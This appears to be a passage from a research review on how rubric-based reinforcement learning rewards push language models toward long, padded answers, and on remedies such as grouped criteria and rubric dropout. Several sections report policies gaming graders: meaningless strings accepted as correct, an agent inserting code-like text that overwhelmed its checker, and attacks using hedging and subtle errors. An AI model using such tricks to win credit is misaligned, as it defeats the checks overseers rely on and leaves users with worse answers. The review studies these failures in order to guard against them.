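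There is some evidence that such burying became common. In the paper, a second model, Doubao-lite, checked the same physician criteria. Before training, Doubao-lite marked a criterion as satisfied where DeepSeek-V4-Pro marked it as unmet in 27.5% of cases. After training, the figure was between 44% and 46%. The authors favour the explanation that the key decision is often present but hard to find, so a lenient grader accepts it and a strict one does not. But Doubao-lite belongs to the same family as the grader that supplied the training reward, so the policy may also have learned to write text that this family tends to accept.

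### Outside medicine

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* trained separate policies for science, dialogue and writing. Physician criteria don't fit these domains, so the authors scored responses to 200 prompts in each domain on four general criteria. A response should address the main request first, adapt to the user's situation, contain only helpful material without repetition, and separate supported claims from uncertain ones. The table shows the untrained model's average score and the change after training. The last two columns give the share of decided comparisons in which a grader without the rubric preferred the untrained model.

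| Domain | Untrained score | Change after training | DeepSeek-V4-Pro prefers the untrained model | GPT-5.6-luna prefers the untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 50.0 | −28.9 | 65.7% | 93.6% |
| Science | 52.2 | −11.2 | 1.2% | 90.3% |
| Dialogue | 45.6 | −7.1 | 24.3% | 44.9% |
| Writing | 38.9 | +16.0 | 0.0% | 1.4% |

Medicine is the worst case, while writing improved by every measure. Besides the 16-point gain, the model's score on WritingBench, a set of writing tasks, rose from 49.2 before training to 64.6 after. The paper does not establish why. Perhaps someone who asks for a story or a report wants the text itself, so an extra paragraph doesn't make an answer harder to find. The untrained model also had its lowest score in writing, so it had the most room to improve there.

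The two graders disagreed sharply about the science answers. DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the trained policy in 262 of 300 comparisons and the untrained model in 3. GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model in 151 and the trained policy in 15, with the rest undecided. The trained answers were more complete, and their coverage on ResearchQA, a set of scholarly questions, rose from 51.8 to 62.9. But even among the answers that DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred, at most 1% passed its own criterion on helpful material and repetition, compared with 35% to 42% for the untrained model. Completeness apparently outweighed length when DeepSeek-V4-Pro judged whole answers, but not when GPT-5.6-luna did.

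Which grader is right depends on what the user wants, so the comparison can't determine it. A researcher surveying a field might agree with the first, while a student who wants one result might agree with the second.

The effects were also milder in science in the other experiments. Ryu and colleagues' answers grew from 2,673 to 4,453 characters, coverage rose from 27.3% to 31.4%, and precision fell from 41.8% to 33.5%. GPT-5.4 preferred the trained policy to the base model in 38.6% of comparisons, far more than the 3.1% in medicine. Mahmoud and colleagues' science answers grew by a factor of 1.6 and won 37.6% of comparisons. On ResearchQA, however, Ryu and colleagues' policy won only 16.1% of comparisons, even though its coverage rose from 48.3% to 64.4%.

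Rubric training can still improve a model's scores on other tests. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the smaller model's average over seven benchmarks rose from 39.2 to 45.6. Its score on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, rose from 41.1 to 44.7. Its score fell only on MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from medical exams, from 65.2 to 62.6. The larger model's MedQA score barely changed. Because these tests have a single correct choice, padding an answer doesn't raise the score, and the small changes suggest that the models' medical knowledge stayed largely intact while their way of answering changed.

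### A rubric reward that may shorten answers

Rubric training may not always make answers longer. Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues (2026), in *Health-SCORE*, trained medical models with a different kind of rubric, and the models' answers reportedly became shorter. That result is unconfirmed and shouldn't be given much weight, but several features of the method could plausibly shorten answers.

Yang and colleagues work at Optum AI, part of a health-services company. They began with physicians' criteria from the part of HealthBench that deals with health data, grouped those that express the same principle, and had experts review the groups. This left 29 general criteria, for example that a response should stay faithful to the available evidence. For each prompt, a language model selects the relevant ones. The reward is

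$$r = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c \in C} s_c$$

where $C$ is the set of selected criteria. The value of $s_c$ is +1 if the response satisfies a positive criterion, −1 if it satisfies a negative one, and 0 otherwise.

This is still additive aggregation, so the sum alone can't explain shorter answers, but the content of the criteria might. A policy can satisfy "describes whiplash" by naming one more injury, but it can't make an answer more faithful to a laboratory report by adding facts that aren't in the report. Each negative criterion also counts as much as a positive one, whereas absence-based criteria carry little weight in RubricHub.

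Another difference, which may matter even more, is that Yang and colleagues put the selected criteria into the prompt during training, so the policy can read what the grader will check. Mahmoud and colleagues' panel of three graders gave their untrained medical model a score of 0.75 when it could read the rubric and 0.25 when it could not. Much of the missing coverage is therefore due to the model not having the criteria. A policy that can read them has less incentive to mention everything that might be in the rubric.

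The tasks also differ, since health-data tasks include writing structured clinical notes, where the source material limits what belongs in the answer. Yang and colleagues' models reason in a separate passage that the grader doesn't see, so they can consider many possibilities without listing them all for the user. Finally, the training penalises the policy for moving far from the original model. This can't be enough on its own to keep answers short, because Mahmoud and colleagues applied such a penalty too and their model's answers still nearly tripled in length.

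All of these features changed at once, so the comparison can't show which of them matters. A useful experiment would be to train the same model twice on the same questions, showing it the criteria in only one run.

### How far the graders can be trusted

The rubric-free comparisons in Mahmoud and colleagues and Ryu and colleagues share a weakness because they use the same grader instructions. Under these instructions, conciseness is one of the five qualities, and a response that "lists many items but gets several wrong" should score below a shorter, accurate one. A grader following them will naturally mark down a policy that has learned to write long lists.

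We can check how much of the result depends on the conciseness rating by leaving it out of the average. In Mahmoud and colleagues' run, the other four ratings fell by 0.26 points on average, so the base model still scores slightly higher. But the relevance scale also penalises padding. Without relevance, the remaining three ratings (completeness, correctness and safety) rose by 0.02 on average, which is almost no change. In Ryu and colleagues' run, the average fell by 0.75 without conciseness and by 0.37 without conciseness or relevance. The loss of quality in the milder case therefore comes almost entirely from padding and straying off topic, with the content about as good as before, while in the more extreme case the content itself seems to have got worse.

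The loss is still real, because people have to read these answers. But how much it matters depends on how much one values brevity, which the graders' instructions had partly fixed in advance.

The physician criteria in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* are better evidence in this respect, because doctors wrote them before this training and for another purpose. Their weakness is the grader, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. On a HealthBench test of agreement with physicians, it scored 0.62, close to the 0.65 that physicians reach among themselves. On criteria about response complexity, however, it scored 0.45 against the physicians' 0.57, and these criteria would matter most for long answers.

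The size of the effect also depends on the grader. Appropriateness fell by 28.1 points when graded by DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 19.3 by GPT-5.6-luna and 8.2 by Doubao-lite. Scores fell under all three, so the direction seems reliable, but a claim like "less than half its original level" holds for only some of them.

No humans compared the models' answers from before and after training in any of these experiments. Mahmoud and colleagues checked their panel of models against medical and scientific experts, but only on whether a response meets a single criterion, so we don't know whether doctors or patients would also prefer the base model's answers overall. We would learn more from a blind comparison by a few dozen physicians than from another panel of models, and it would be cheap relative to the training.

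The three medical results aren't fully independent either. They all come from training Qwen models on questions and criteria from RubricHub, whose medical rubrics are unusually long. Mahmoud and colleagues trained each configuration only once, so they can't say how much their figures would vary between runs. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* used three seeds, which makes chance an unlikely explanation for the overall pattern, but something about RubricHub or Qwen could still be making the problem worse.

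The effect of model size is harder to judge. Mahmoud and colleagues also trained models with 14 and 32 billion parameters, but used them to study grader mistakes, not length. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, appropriateness fell by 28 points with four billion parameters and by 33 with eight, so a modest increase in size did not prevent the decline. The models that companies deploy are much larger, and developers can combine rubric rewards with other training that discourages padding. The paper notes that evaluations of frontier models on HealthBench now penalise longer answers. Developers evidently regard length as a way to raise the score, but the penalty doesn't measure how much rubric training lengthens a deployed model's answers.

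## Is length the cause, or the way criteria are added up?

Long answers may themselves result from something else in the reward, in which case a tighter length limit may not solve the problem. The grader may be too weak and give credit for content that isn't there. The rubric may lack penalties for the faults that training introduces. Or the problem may be that the scores are summed, so points from easy criteria can offset a missed decision. Researchers have tried changing the grader, the length, the criteria and the sum.

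### A stronger grader

For both medicine and science, Mahmoud and colleagues trained the same model twice, once with GPT-4o-mini as the grader and once with GPT-OSS-120B. On the untrained model's answers, GPT-4o-mini agreed with their panel of three stronger models on 82.9% of medical criteria and 75.8% of scientific ones. GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92.1% in both domains.

| | Medicine, weak grader | Medicine, strong grader | Science, weak grader | Science, strong grader |
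|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in answer length | 4.1 times | 2.8 times | 2.4 times | 1.6 times |
| Loss of overall quality (scale of 1 to 7) | 2.26 | 0.95 | 1.65 | 0.31 |
| New credit that the whole panel rejects | 39%, rising to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend | 63%, rising to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Graders who didn't see the rubric gave the quality ratings. In this comparison, the medical loss with the strong grader is 0.95, slightly below the full panel's 1.02 given earlier. The last row covers criteria that the training grader had started accepting since the previous check, 25 steps before. By the end of the medical run with the weak grader, about two thirds of this new credit was for content that none of the three panel models could find.

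HealthBench scores follow a similar pattern. With the weak grader, the medical policy's score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. With the strong grader, it reached 0.319 at step 350 and stayed close to that. Larger policies had the same problem. With 14 and 32 billion parameters, the share of new credit that the panel rejected also began near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

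Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by the kind of mistake and found three that recur:

- The grader accepts part of a criterion that requires several things (36.0% of cases).
- It treats a claim or a reason as stated when the response at most implies it (34.6%).
- It accepts a related idea, or merely the right topic, in place of the specific claim (29.4%).

The weak grader made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but the three kinds of mistake occurred in nearly the same proportions. All three favour answers that touch briefly on many points, which may be why answers grew longer with the weak grader.

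Still, better grading can't fully solve the problem. With the rubric, the panel models preferred the policy trained with the strong grader to the untrained model, so that policy really had met more criteria. Without the rubric, they preferred the untrained model. The remaining loss must come largely from the content of the criteria or from how the reward combines them.

### Shorter answers

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tests the effect of length by halving the response limit to 4,096 tokens while keeping the additive reward. Average answer length fell by 42%, from 11,700 characters to 6,800. Appropriateness, the score on physicians' criteria that training never used, was 27.1, compared with 26.0 under the original limit. The untrained model scores 54.1, so halving the limit recovered almost none of the appropriateness lost in training.

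The authors conclude that length is not the cause, but the shorter answers still had 6,800 characters, more than twice the untrained model's 3,000. A parent looking for one instruction might struggle with either version. The experiment shows that moderately shorter answers don't help, but it doesn't show whether answers of the original length would.

They also tested a KL penalty, which penalizes the policy for moving away from the original model. At the two weaker settings, answers stayed above 12,000 characters and appropriateness stayed below 28. At the strongest setting, answers averaged 4,100 characters and appropriateness recovered to 49.3, but coverage ended only 1.8 points above the untrained model, compared with a gain of 5.5 without the penalty. The authors think the penalty helps only by stopping the policy from learning. That seems right, but the result also fits the view that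 brevity helps once answers are short enough. A run with the additive reward, no KL penalty and a limit of about 1,000 tokens would help distinguish these explanations.

### New weights and one new criterion

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tested whether changing only the criteria's weights would help. It tripled the weight of every critical criterion, set the weights of duplicates and formatting items to zero, and turned items about needless tests into small penalties. Appropriateness was 25.3, no better than before, and answers grew slightly longer, to 12,400 characters. Tripling the weights evidently didn't offset how much easier the other criteria are to satisfy.

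Adding a criterion worked better. The authors appended one item to every rubric, requiring the response to answer the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking. That item carries between a sixth and a third of the new total weight. With the sum otherwise unchanged, appropriateness rose from 26.0 to 34.2 and coverage from 32.1 to 33.7.

This supports the explanation favoured by Mahmoud and colleagues, that rubrics leave important faults unpenalised. But the new criterion requires nearly the same thing as the physicians' criteria, so the test partly amounts to training the model on the criteria used to evaluate it. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* therefore doesn't count it as part of its own method.

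The training grader also applied the criterion crudely. It failed 54.0% of the untrained model's answers, 81.7% after the authors added terms from the rubric, and only 57.1% after they deleted the key sentence. So the criterion mainly discouraged extra detail and barely penalized missing advice. DeepSeek-V4-Pro reviewed a sample of the untrained model's failed answers and judged 52.0% of the failures unwarranted. Even this unreliable check recovered eight points, which suggests that the original rubrics had very little to restrain added material.

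### Criteria that must hold together

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* proposes ProRubric, a method that still adds up points, but for groups of criteria instead of single ones. Before training, DeepSeek-V4-Pro sorts each rubric's criteria into two to five groups that follow the stages of the task. For urgent medical questions, the stages are ruling out emergencies, working out which examinations are needed, and deciding where the patient should go.

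Let $q_i$ be 1 if the response complies with criterion $i$ and 0 if it doesn't. For a criterion with a negative weight, complying means avoiding the fault. The score $S_k$ of group $k$ is the product of the $q_i$ of all its criteria. The group's weight $V_k$ is the total of their weights, ignoring minus signs. With $K$ groups, the reward is

$$R = \frac{V_1 S_1 + V_2 S_2 + \dots + V_K S_K}{V_1 + V_2 + \dots + V_K}$$

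The product $S_k$ is 1 only if the response complies with every criterion in the group. If the response misses even one, $S_k$ is 0 and the response loses the whole group's weight. This is called conjunctive grouping because the criteria are joined by "and".

Grouping changes the value of one more sentence. Under the ordinary sum, raising the probability $p_i$ of satisfying a positive criterion is worth the same whatever else the response contains. With groups, and assuming that the criteria succeed or fail independently, the expected reward changes with $p_i$ at the rate

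$$\frac{V_k}{V_1 + V_2 + \dots + V_K} \times P_{\text{rest}}$$

where $P_{\text{rest}}$ is the probability that the response complies with all the other criteria in the same group.

Suppose a group has five criteria worth 10 points each, and a sentence raises the chance of satisfying one of them by 0.1. If the points are simply added up, the sentence adds 1 point on average. If the group earns its 50 points only when all five criteria are met, the sentence adds 50 × 0.1 times the probability that the other four are met. That is about 3.3 points if each of the four independently has a 90% chance, and 0.3 if each has a 50% chance. All-or-nothing scoring therefore makes a sentence worth more when it helps complete a nearly finished group, and much less when the rest of the group is unlikely to be satisfied.

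For the patient with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident, ProRubric turns the 32 criteria into four groups:

| Group | Weight | Some conditions that fail the whole group |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising an emergency | 59 | No recommendation of urgent evaluation; treating the situation as non-urgent |
| Possible causes | 118 | Only harmless explanations; a definite diagnosis |
| Expected examinations | 36 | No mention of CT scans of both regions |
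| Clear communication | 20 | Unexplained jargon; no closing summary of the safety message |

When the points were simply added up, naming whiplash earned 7 of 233. Now it earns nothing by itself, but it could earn all 118 points for the possible causes if the response already met every other criterion in that group.

Each group's description ends with a failure clause, shown in the right-hand column. If the clause applies, the group scores zero whatever else the response includes, whereas a response can offset an ordinary deduction by earning points elsewhere. This matters for faults that no criterion mentions, such as delaying urgent care.

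The product is an idealisation, because in practice the grader reads the group's rewritten description and gives a single verdict. If the product held exactly, with about eight criteria per group and a 70% chance of satisfying each, a response would complete a group only 6% of the time, and most rewards would be close to zero. The paper reports that the trained policy satisfies most of its groups, so the grader probably applies the descriptions less strictly than the formula suggests.

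### What happens when only the aggregation changes

The table below gives the medical results from *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* for the four-billion-parameter model. All figures for trained policies are averages over three seeds.

| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Ordinary sum | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
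| Ordinary sum, shorter limit | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
| Ordinary sum, new weights | 25.3 | 32.0 | 12,400 |
| Same criteria, grouped word for word | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
| Whole checklist scored at once | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |
| ProRubric without failure clauses | 34.5 | 34.9 | 10,600 |
| ProRubric with partial credit for groups | 36.3 | 35.1 | 11,500 |
| ProRubric with a single group | 36.9 | 33.5 | 9,600 |

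Grouping the original criteria without rewording them recovers 8.9 of the 28.1 points lost, about a third. This is the cleanest test of the effect of adding up criteria, because it changes only how the grader's verdicts are turned into points.

Scoring the whole checklist at once, with a single rating from 1 to 10, does as well as ProRubric and needs no groups or failure clauses. This method also did best for Gunjal and colleagues. An eight-billion-parameter model scored 47.6 with it, compared with 45.8 with ProRubric and 29.5 when the criteria were summed. A developer with an additive reward could therefore get most of the benefit by changing the grader's instructions, but would no longer see where each point came from.

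Partial credit also works nearly as well, so the strict "all or nothing" rule doesn't seem essential. The better rewards all have the grader judge the criteria together. The partial-credit version is also the best evidence that length isn't the only cause, because its answers are almost as long as those from the ordinary sum but score 10 points higher on appropriateness.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro both wrote the groups and scored appropriateness, which could have biased the results. But when Doubao-lite wrote the groups instead, the score changed by less than two points, and grouping the criteria word for word involves no rewriting. GPT-5.6-luna, from another model family, also scored all the grouped and whole-checklist rewards above the sum. However, it gave the word-for-word groups 22.4 and ProRubric 20.3, so the added benefit of rewriting the criteria and adding failure clauses is uncertain in medicine.

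The edit test described earlier gives a view of the same rewards before any training.

| Edit | Ordinary sum | Grouped word for word | ProRubric | Whole checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name an item without analysing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 | +1.4 |
| Name only the topic | −0.4 | +0.6 | −3.8 | −1.7 |
| Add a needless, risky test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 | −4.5 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 | −1.2 |
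| Paraphrase | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 | +1.0 |

Grouping removes the gain from name-dropping. Adding the needless test now lowers the score under ProRubric, presumably because of the failure clauses, and under the whole-checklist rating as well. But deleting the key advice lowers the score only slightly under any of the rewards. This fits poorly with the claim that the sum's main defect is letting easy points make up for a missed decision, since grouping should then have made the deletion lower the score much more. Some answers may repeat the advice elsewhere, as noted earlier, but that applies to every reward alike. These results are better evidence that grouping discourages low-effort additions than that it protects the essential content.

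### What grouping leaves unsolved

ProRubric's answers still average 9,800 characters, more than three times the untrained model's, and its appropriateness is 17 points lower. Graders who saw no rubric disagreed about whether its answers were better than the untrained model's. In medicine, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model in 33.1% of decided pairs, while GPT-5.6-luna preferred it in 80.2%.

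According to *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the remaining gap exists because the reward still adds up the groups, so further material can still earn points. Two results cast doubt on this. The version with a single group has nothing left to add up, yet its appropriateness is 36.9, the same as ProRubric's. The whole-checklist rating doesn't involve a sum either, and its appropriateness is only 36.7. If addition between groups explained the rest of the fall, both should have come much closer to 54.1.

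A more likely reason is the content of the criteria. Several of the failure conditions for the accident patient penalise omissions, such as leaving out CT scans or the closing summary, so a policy has to write more to avoid them. Judging presence-based criteria together can stop isolated mentions from being rewarded, but it still rewards complete answers, which are long.

Merging everything into one group also weakens the learning signal. For 63–66% of prompts, all eight responses received the same reward, so the policy learned nothing from them, and coverage reached 33.5 instead of 35.0. A rating from 1 to 10 avoids much of this problem because it can separate responses that would all pass or all fail a single test.

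Grouping mainly slows the decline in appropriateness and does less to limit its final size. In the repeated medical runs described earlier, appropriateness fell to 35.9 in the first 50 steps with the sum but only to 50.3 with ProRubric, though it ended at 35.3 with ProRubric. Early stopping might therefore work with grouped rewards, if coverage has already improved by then. Combining ProRubric with a moderate KL penalty gave another compromise, with appropriateness of 48.0, coverage of 30.5 and answers of 4,900 characters. The same penalty with the ordinary sum left appropriateness at 27.9. The authors had predicted that ProRubric would lead by at least 5 points under the strongest penalty, but it led by 4.3.

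The results also vary by domain. In dialogue, grouping the criteria word for word brought appropriateness back to the untrained model's level. In science, grouping the original wording, rating the whole list, and rewriting the criteria one by one each recovered at most 3.2 of the 11.2 points lost, while ProRubric recovered 7.5. Science criteria often ask for a step in a derivation, and the authors suggest that a grader struggles to judge several of these together unless they are first rewritten as a coherent requirement. ProRubric did slightly worse than summing the criteria on ResearchQA, where the questions call for broad surveys and its answers sometimes left out minor methods.

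### Dropping criteria at random

*Rubric Dropout*, from August 2026, still adds up criteria but changes which ones count. At each training step, the method removes a random share of every rubric, leaving at least three criteria, and calculates the reward from the rest. It scores all responses to the same prompt on the same shortened rubric so that their scores are comparable. A stock phrase that satisfies "well organised" earns credit only on the steps when that criterion is kept.

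On average, dropout doesn't change the incentives. If the method drops half of the criteria, each one contributes half as much to the expected difference between responses, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation largely cancels this uniform change. Dropout does add noise, which is greatest when a response's advantage depends on one heavily weighted criterion. The paper offers this as an intuition for why dropout might help, not as an established mechanism.

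The experiments used GPT-4o-mini as the grader during training and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a stronger grader for checking. Without dropout, an eight-billion-parameter policy trained on medical questions peaked at 31.2% on HealthBench-Hard, a difficult subset of HealthBench, when Claude graded it. Claude's scores then declined while GPT-4o-mini's kept rising. Averaged over steps 400 to 600, Claude's score was 28.2% without dropout and 30.1% with half of the criteria removed. On ResearchQA, the figures were 50.4% and 57.4%. Removing 60% of the medical criteria gave 27.7%, slightly worse than removing none.

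The medical gain may be due to chance. Most settings had a single run, but *Rubric Dropout* reports two runs of the four-billion-parameter medical policy with half of the criteria removed. One scored 26.2% and the other 23.1%, against 23.2% without dropout. These two runs used the same settings but differed by three points, which is more than the two-point gain at eight billion parameters. The seven-point gain in science is more convincing, but the science score still fell 16.4 points after its peak with dropout, compared with 21.5 without it.

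A refinement removes similar criteria together. If three criteria reward the same behaviour and each is removed independently with a 50% chance, all three disappear only 12.5% of the time, so the policy usually still gets credit for the behaviour. Removing them as a block raises the chance that all three disappear to 50%. Block removal beat independent removal in both domains at all three model sizes, by 0.8 to 2.8 points.

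These scores measure coverage according to a stronger grader. Dropout may make a weak grader harder to exploit, but the experiments don't test whether dropout stops a policy from burying good advice under correct material that a strong grader would also credit.

### Making credit depend on earlier steps

Lv, Chen and colleagues take a different approach in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (June 2026). They are concerned that adding up criteria scores gives credit for a later step even when the response has failed a step it depends on. They use a graph of the relations between criteria to withhold credit until the prerequisites are met.

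Suppose a response to the bicarbonate question explains why doctors correct only part of the deficit at first, then recommends the full 780 mEq anyway. If the criteria are added up, the response still gets 4 points for the explanation. It would get none of those points if the correct dose were a prerequisite.

Conjunctive grouping would withhold those points too, but it would also deny credit for the right dose if the explanation were missing. A prerequisite works in only one direction, so it can preserve credit for a brief answer that gets the main decision right. However, someone has to specify which items depend on which in each rubric, a step that *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* avoids by grouping a plain list. That paper doesn't compare the two methods. Prerequisites alone would also do little about padding, because once a response has made the correct decision, every further item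 that depends on it can earn points.

### How the explanations fit together

The explanations are compatible because they concern different steps in producing the reward. A weak grader is more likely to give credit for a loosely relevant sentence. A rubric without penalties doesn't lower the score for a useless sentence. Summing the criteria adds credit for each match separately, whether or not the response has dealt with the main problem. All three lead to longer answers, and the length itself does harm when a reader can't find the advice.

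The strongest evidence that there is more than one cause comes from combining remedies. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, ProRubric alone raised appropriateness by 10.8 points compared with summing the criteria, and the added criterion alone raised it by 8.2. Together they raised it by 17.1, nearly the 19.0-point total of the separate gains. So each remedy mostly corrects something the other doesn't. Even with both, appropriateness is 43.1, which is 11 points below the untrained model.

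Part of that remainder may come from the grader, because the paper changed the models that evaluated the answers but always used Doubao-mini as the grader in training. Mahmoud and colleagues changed the training grader but still summed the criteria. Nobody has yet combined a stronger training grader with grouped criteria. The evidence so far shows that summing criteria contributes to the decline in medicine and dialogue, but not that it is the main cause.

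## Do models hedge and contradict themselves to collect credit?

There is much less evidence that rubric rewards make models hedge or contradict themselves than that they make models write longer answers. Contradictions are harder to measure than length because someone has to read an answer closely to notice that one section reverses another. None of the training results above includes a separate count of such reversals.

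Four behaviours might earn credit without helping the reader. The examples here are invented.

| Behaviour | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Listing several candidates when only one can be right | When did the bridge open? | "1931, 1932 or 1933." |
| Arguing both sides without a verdict | Should I repair my old car or replace it? | "A repair costs less today. A newer car would be more reliable. Both options have real advantages." |
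| Recommending something and later its opposite | Can I take ibuprofen this week, before my operation? | Under "Managing pain": "Take ibuprofen as needed." Under "Preparing for surgery": "Stop ibuprofen a week beforehand." |
| Staying too vague to be wrong | How much should I save each month? | "Save an amount that suits your circumstances and review it regularly." |

Only the ibuprofen answer strictly contradicts itself. The list of years could be honest if the model doesn't know the year, and the two-sided answer could be honest if the choice about the car is close.

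Presence-based criteria can reward the first three behaviours because each adds content to the answer. Vagueness avoids penalties for false statements but rarely meets a criterion that requires a specific fact. In the edit test described earlier, for example, naming only the topic brought no gain. Training on RubricHub, where presence-based criteria dominate, should therefore discourage vagueness. A reward based mostly on penalties for errors would be more likely to encourage it.

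### Short questions with one right answer

The incentive to list candidates is easiest to see when the grader has a single reference answer. In *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026), the grader must mark a response correct if it "matches, implies or covers" the reference, and must ignore any explanation or linguistic cues. Read literally, these instructions mean that if a question asks when a bridge opened, "1931, 1932 or 1933" gets full credit when the reference is any of those years. This weakness in the wording doesn't show that any model has exploited it.

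OpenAI's SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions introduced in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), has stricter rules. Its grader marks each response "correct", "incorrect" or "not attempted". The rule for correct answers, reprinted in *Seeking and Updating with Live Visual Knowledge* (2025), allows a response to hedge or guess as long as it fully includes the reference answer and contains no incorrect information or contradictions. The rule for incorrect answers, reprinted in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025), counts a false statement as incorrect even if it begins with "it is possible that". Vague numbers get no credit either. In SimpleQA's example, "120k" is correct, "113k" is incorrect and "around 100k" counts as not attempted.

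These rules don't make clear how to grade an answer like "Perhaps 1931, but most likely 1932", which includes the right year but also a wrong one. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), a revised version of the test, allows a response to mention several candidates if it eventually commits to the right one. A response that never commits counts as not attempted.

Suppose the bridge opened in 1932. Applied literally, the three sets of instructions give these verdicts:

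| Response | "Matches, implies or covers" | SimpleQA | SimpleQA Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| "1932" | correct | correct | correct |
| "1931, 1932 or 1933" | correct | not correct | not attempted |
| "Perhaps 1931, but most likely 1932" | correct | unclear | correct |
| "Probably 1931" | incorrect | incorrect | incorrect |
| "The early 1930s" | unclear | not attempted | not attempted |

Under the revised rules, a list earns the same as "I don't know". Suppose a reward gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for no attempt and −1 for an incorrect one. A policy whose best guess is right 40% of the time averages −0.2 by guessing and 0 by giving a list, but it would also get 0 by saying "I don't know".

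Both approaches are still in use. *LiveNewsBench* (2026), which tests how well models search the web for recent news, keeps SimpleQA's original wording. *Cortex* (2026) uses a shorter prompt that counts an answer as incorrect if it is contradictory or adds a false claim.

*When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) has the grader fill in a form. The grader first records whether the response commits to a single answer or offers two or more candidates without choosing. It compares the answer with the reference only if the response commits to one. The order matters because a grader that looks for the reference answer first may find it among the candidates and not check whether the response chose one.

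These rules work because the question asks for one item. A medical answer checked against 30 criteria contains several decisions, such as the diagnosis and the dose, and a grader would need to apply such a rule to each one separately.

### Do policies learn to list answers?

A limited search found no direct reports of a policy learning to list candidate answers. One reason may be that exact checkers in mathematics often check only one answer. For example, the checker in *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) compares the last boxed answer with the reference, so listing several answers would earn no extra credit.

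The closest experiment is in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), which trains a four-billion-parameter policy against several weakened verifiers while an exact verifier records the true reward of every response. One weakened verifier replaces the exact check with a looser test of sufficiency, which the paper groups with recall. In every replication run, the policy trained with this verifier earned a lower true reward than one trained with the exact verifier, and the difference was statistically significant in most runs. A second lenient verifier lowered the true reward even more. Training with an LLM judge did not lower it, which the paper attributes to the judge's errors leaving the ranking of responses unchanged.

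This exploitation grew with the reward, which, like a reward for coverage, gave credit too easily. But a fall in true reward doesn't show whether the policy listed answers or found some other way to pass the looser test.

Lyu and colleagues examine which exploit a policy discovers first. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on mathematics problems, with a language model as the only source of reward. The exploits were meaningless responses, such as a lone opening brace or the words "Thought process:", which some graders mark as correct. Before training, the researchers estimated each pattern's "exposure", the expected number of rewarded examples per training step:

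$$\text{exposure} = N \times p \times f$$

where $N$ is the number of responses per step, $p$ is the share of responses that show the pattern, and $f$ is the probability that the grader accepts it.

In all 12 main runs where exploitation occurred, the policy first exploited the pattern with the highest exposure. That pattern had the highest acceptance rate in only six of those runs. No pattern with an exposure below 1.92 became established in the main runs. The researchers first had to add the patterns to the model's fine-tuning data, because the original model produced them in only 19 of 174,760 responses. Without this addition, they observed no exploitation in 300 training steps.

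For contradictions, the same calculation gives an exposure of only about 0.05, even if the grader credited every contradictory response. This uses the 512 responses per step in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* and the rate of one in 10,000 assumed earlier. Reaching the threshold of 1.92 would take about one contradictory response in 270. That threshold comes from a different model and a reward based only on whether the answer is right or wrong, so it may not apply to rubrics. Still, the comparison suggests that a policy would learn to hedge more easily than to contradict itself, because ordinary models already hedge often.

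Lyu and colleagues found exploitation only on hard problems. On those problems, an accepted exploit may be the only rewarded response in its group, and its advantage was about 2.6 times as large as on easy problems. Contradictions would also increase reward most when the policy's best guess is usually wrong, so researchers looking for them should start with difficult questions.

### Caution in longer answers

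Safety disclaimers became much more common when Mahmoud and colleagues trained a model on medical tasks with a rubric reward, though the base model already wrote some. This is the clearest sign that cautious language grows under such a reward. But an answer can advise the user to see a doctor and still make a firm recommendation, so more disclaimers don't mean that the model became non-committal.

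The little evidence on contradictions from the same run points the other way. The trained policy did slightly better on the type of criterion that covers internal contradictions. But that type also covers factual errors, so a drop in factual errors could have hidden an increase in contradictions.

Policies can learn to confuse a grader without being told to. *Gaia2* (2026), a set of tests for AI agents, describes an agent that learned during training to insert strings resembling increasingly complex code into its actions. The strings overwhelmed the language model checking the results, which then accepted wrong ones. Adding a check on style stopped the exploit. This behaviour also grew with the reward, but obscuring an answer with code is different from qualifying it or arguing both sides.

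### Hedging on request

*PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) studies strategic hedging directly, but does so by asking a model to produce it. It audits criteria intended for use across many prompts by having one model attack them. The attacker, Kimi-K2-Thinking, receives a criterion, a user's request and a good reference answer, and must write a response that scores at least 7 out of 10 on the criterion while violating its intent.

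The researchers assign each attempt one of six strategies. One is "Hedging and Vagueness", which means using qualifiers to avoid being wrong while giving the user nothing to act on. The others are impressive formatting, irrelevant elaboration, false authority, needless complexity, and mixing correct information with subtle errors.

DeepSeek-V3 grades each response. If the score is at least 7, a third model, Mistral-Large-3, judges whether the response earned the score or exploited the criterion. Its instructions list nine warning signs, any one of which is enough to classify the response as exploitation. The last is "pervasive strategic hedging", which means that the response is deliberately vague throughout to avoid making any verifiable claim.

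When Roy and colleagues used criteria generated by their own method, 46.4% of attacks received a high score and counted as exploits. They then revised the criteria, for example by capping the score or naming behaviour that should earn no credit. These revisions reduced the figure to 36.0% with little change in agreement between graders.

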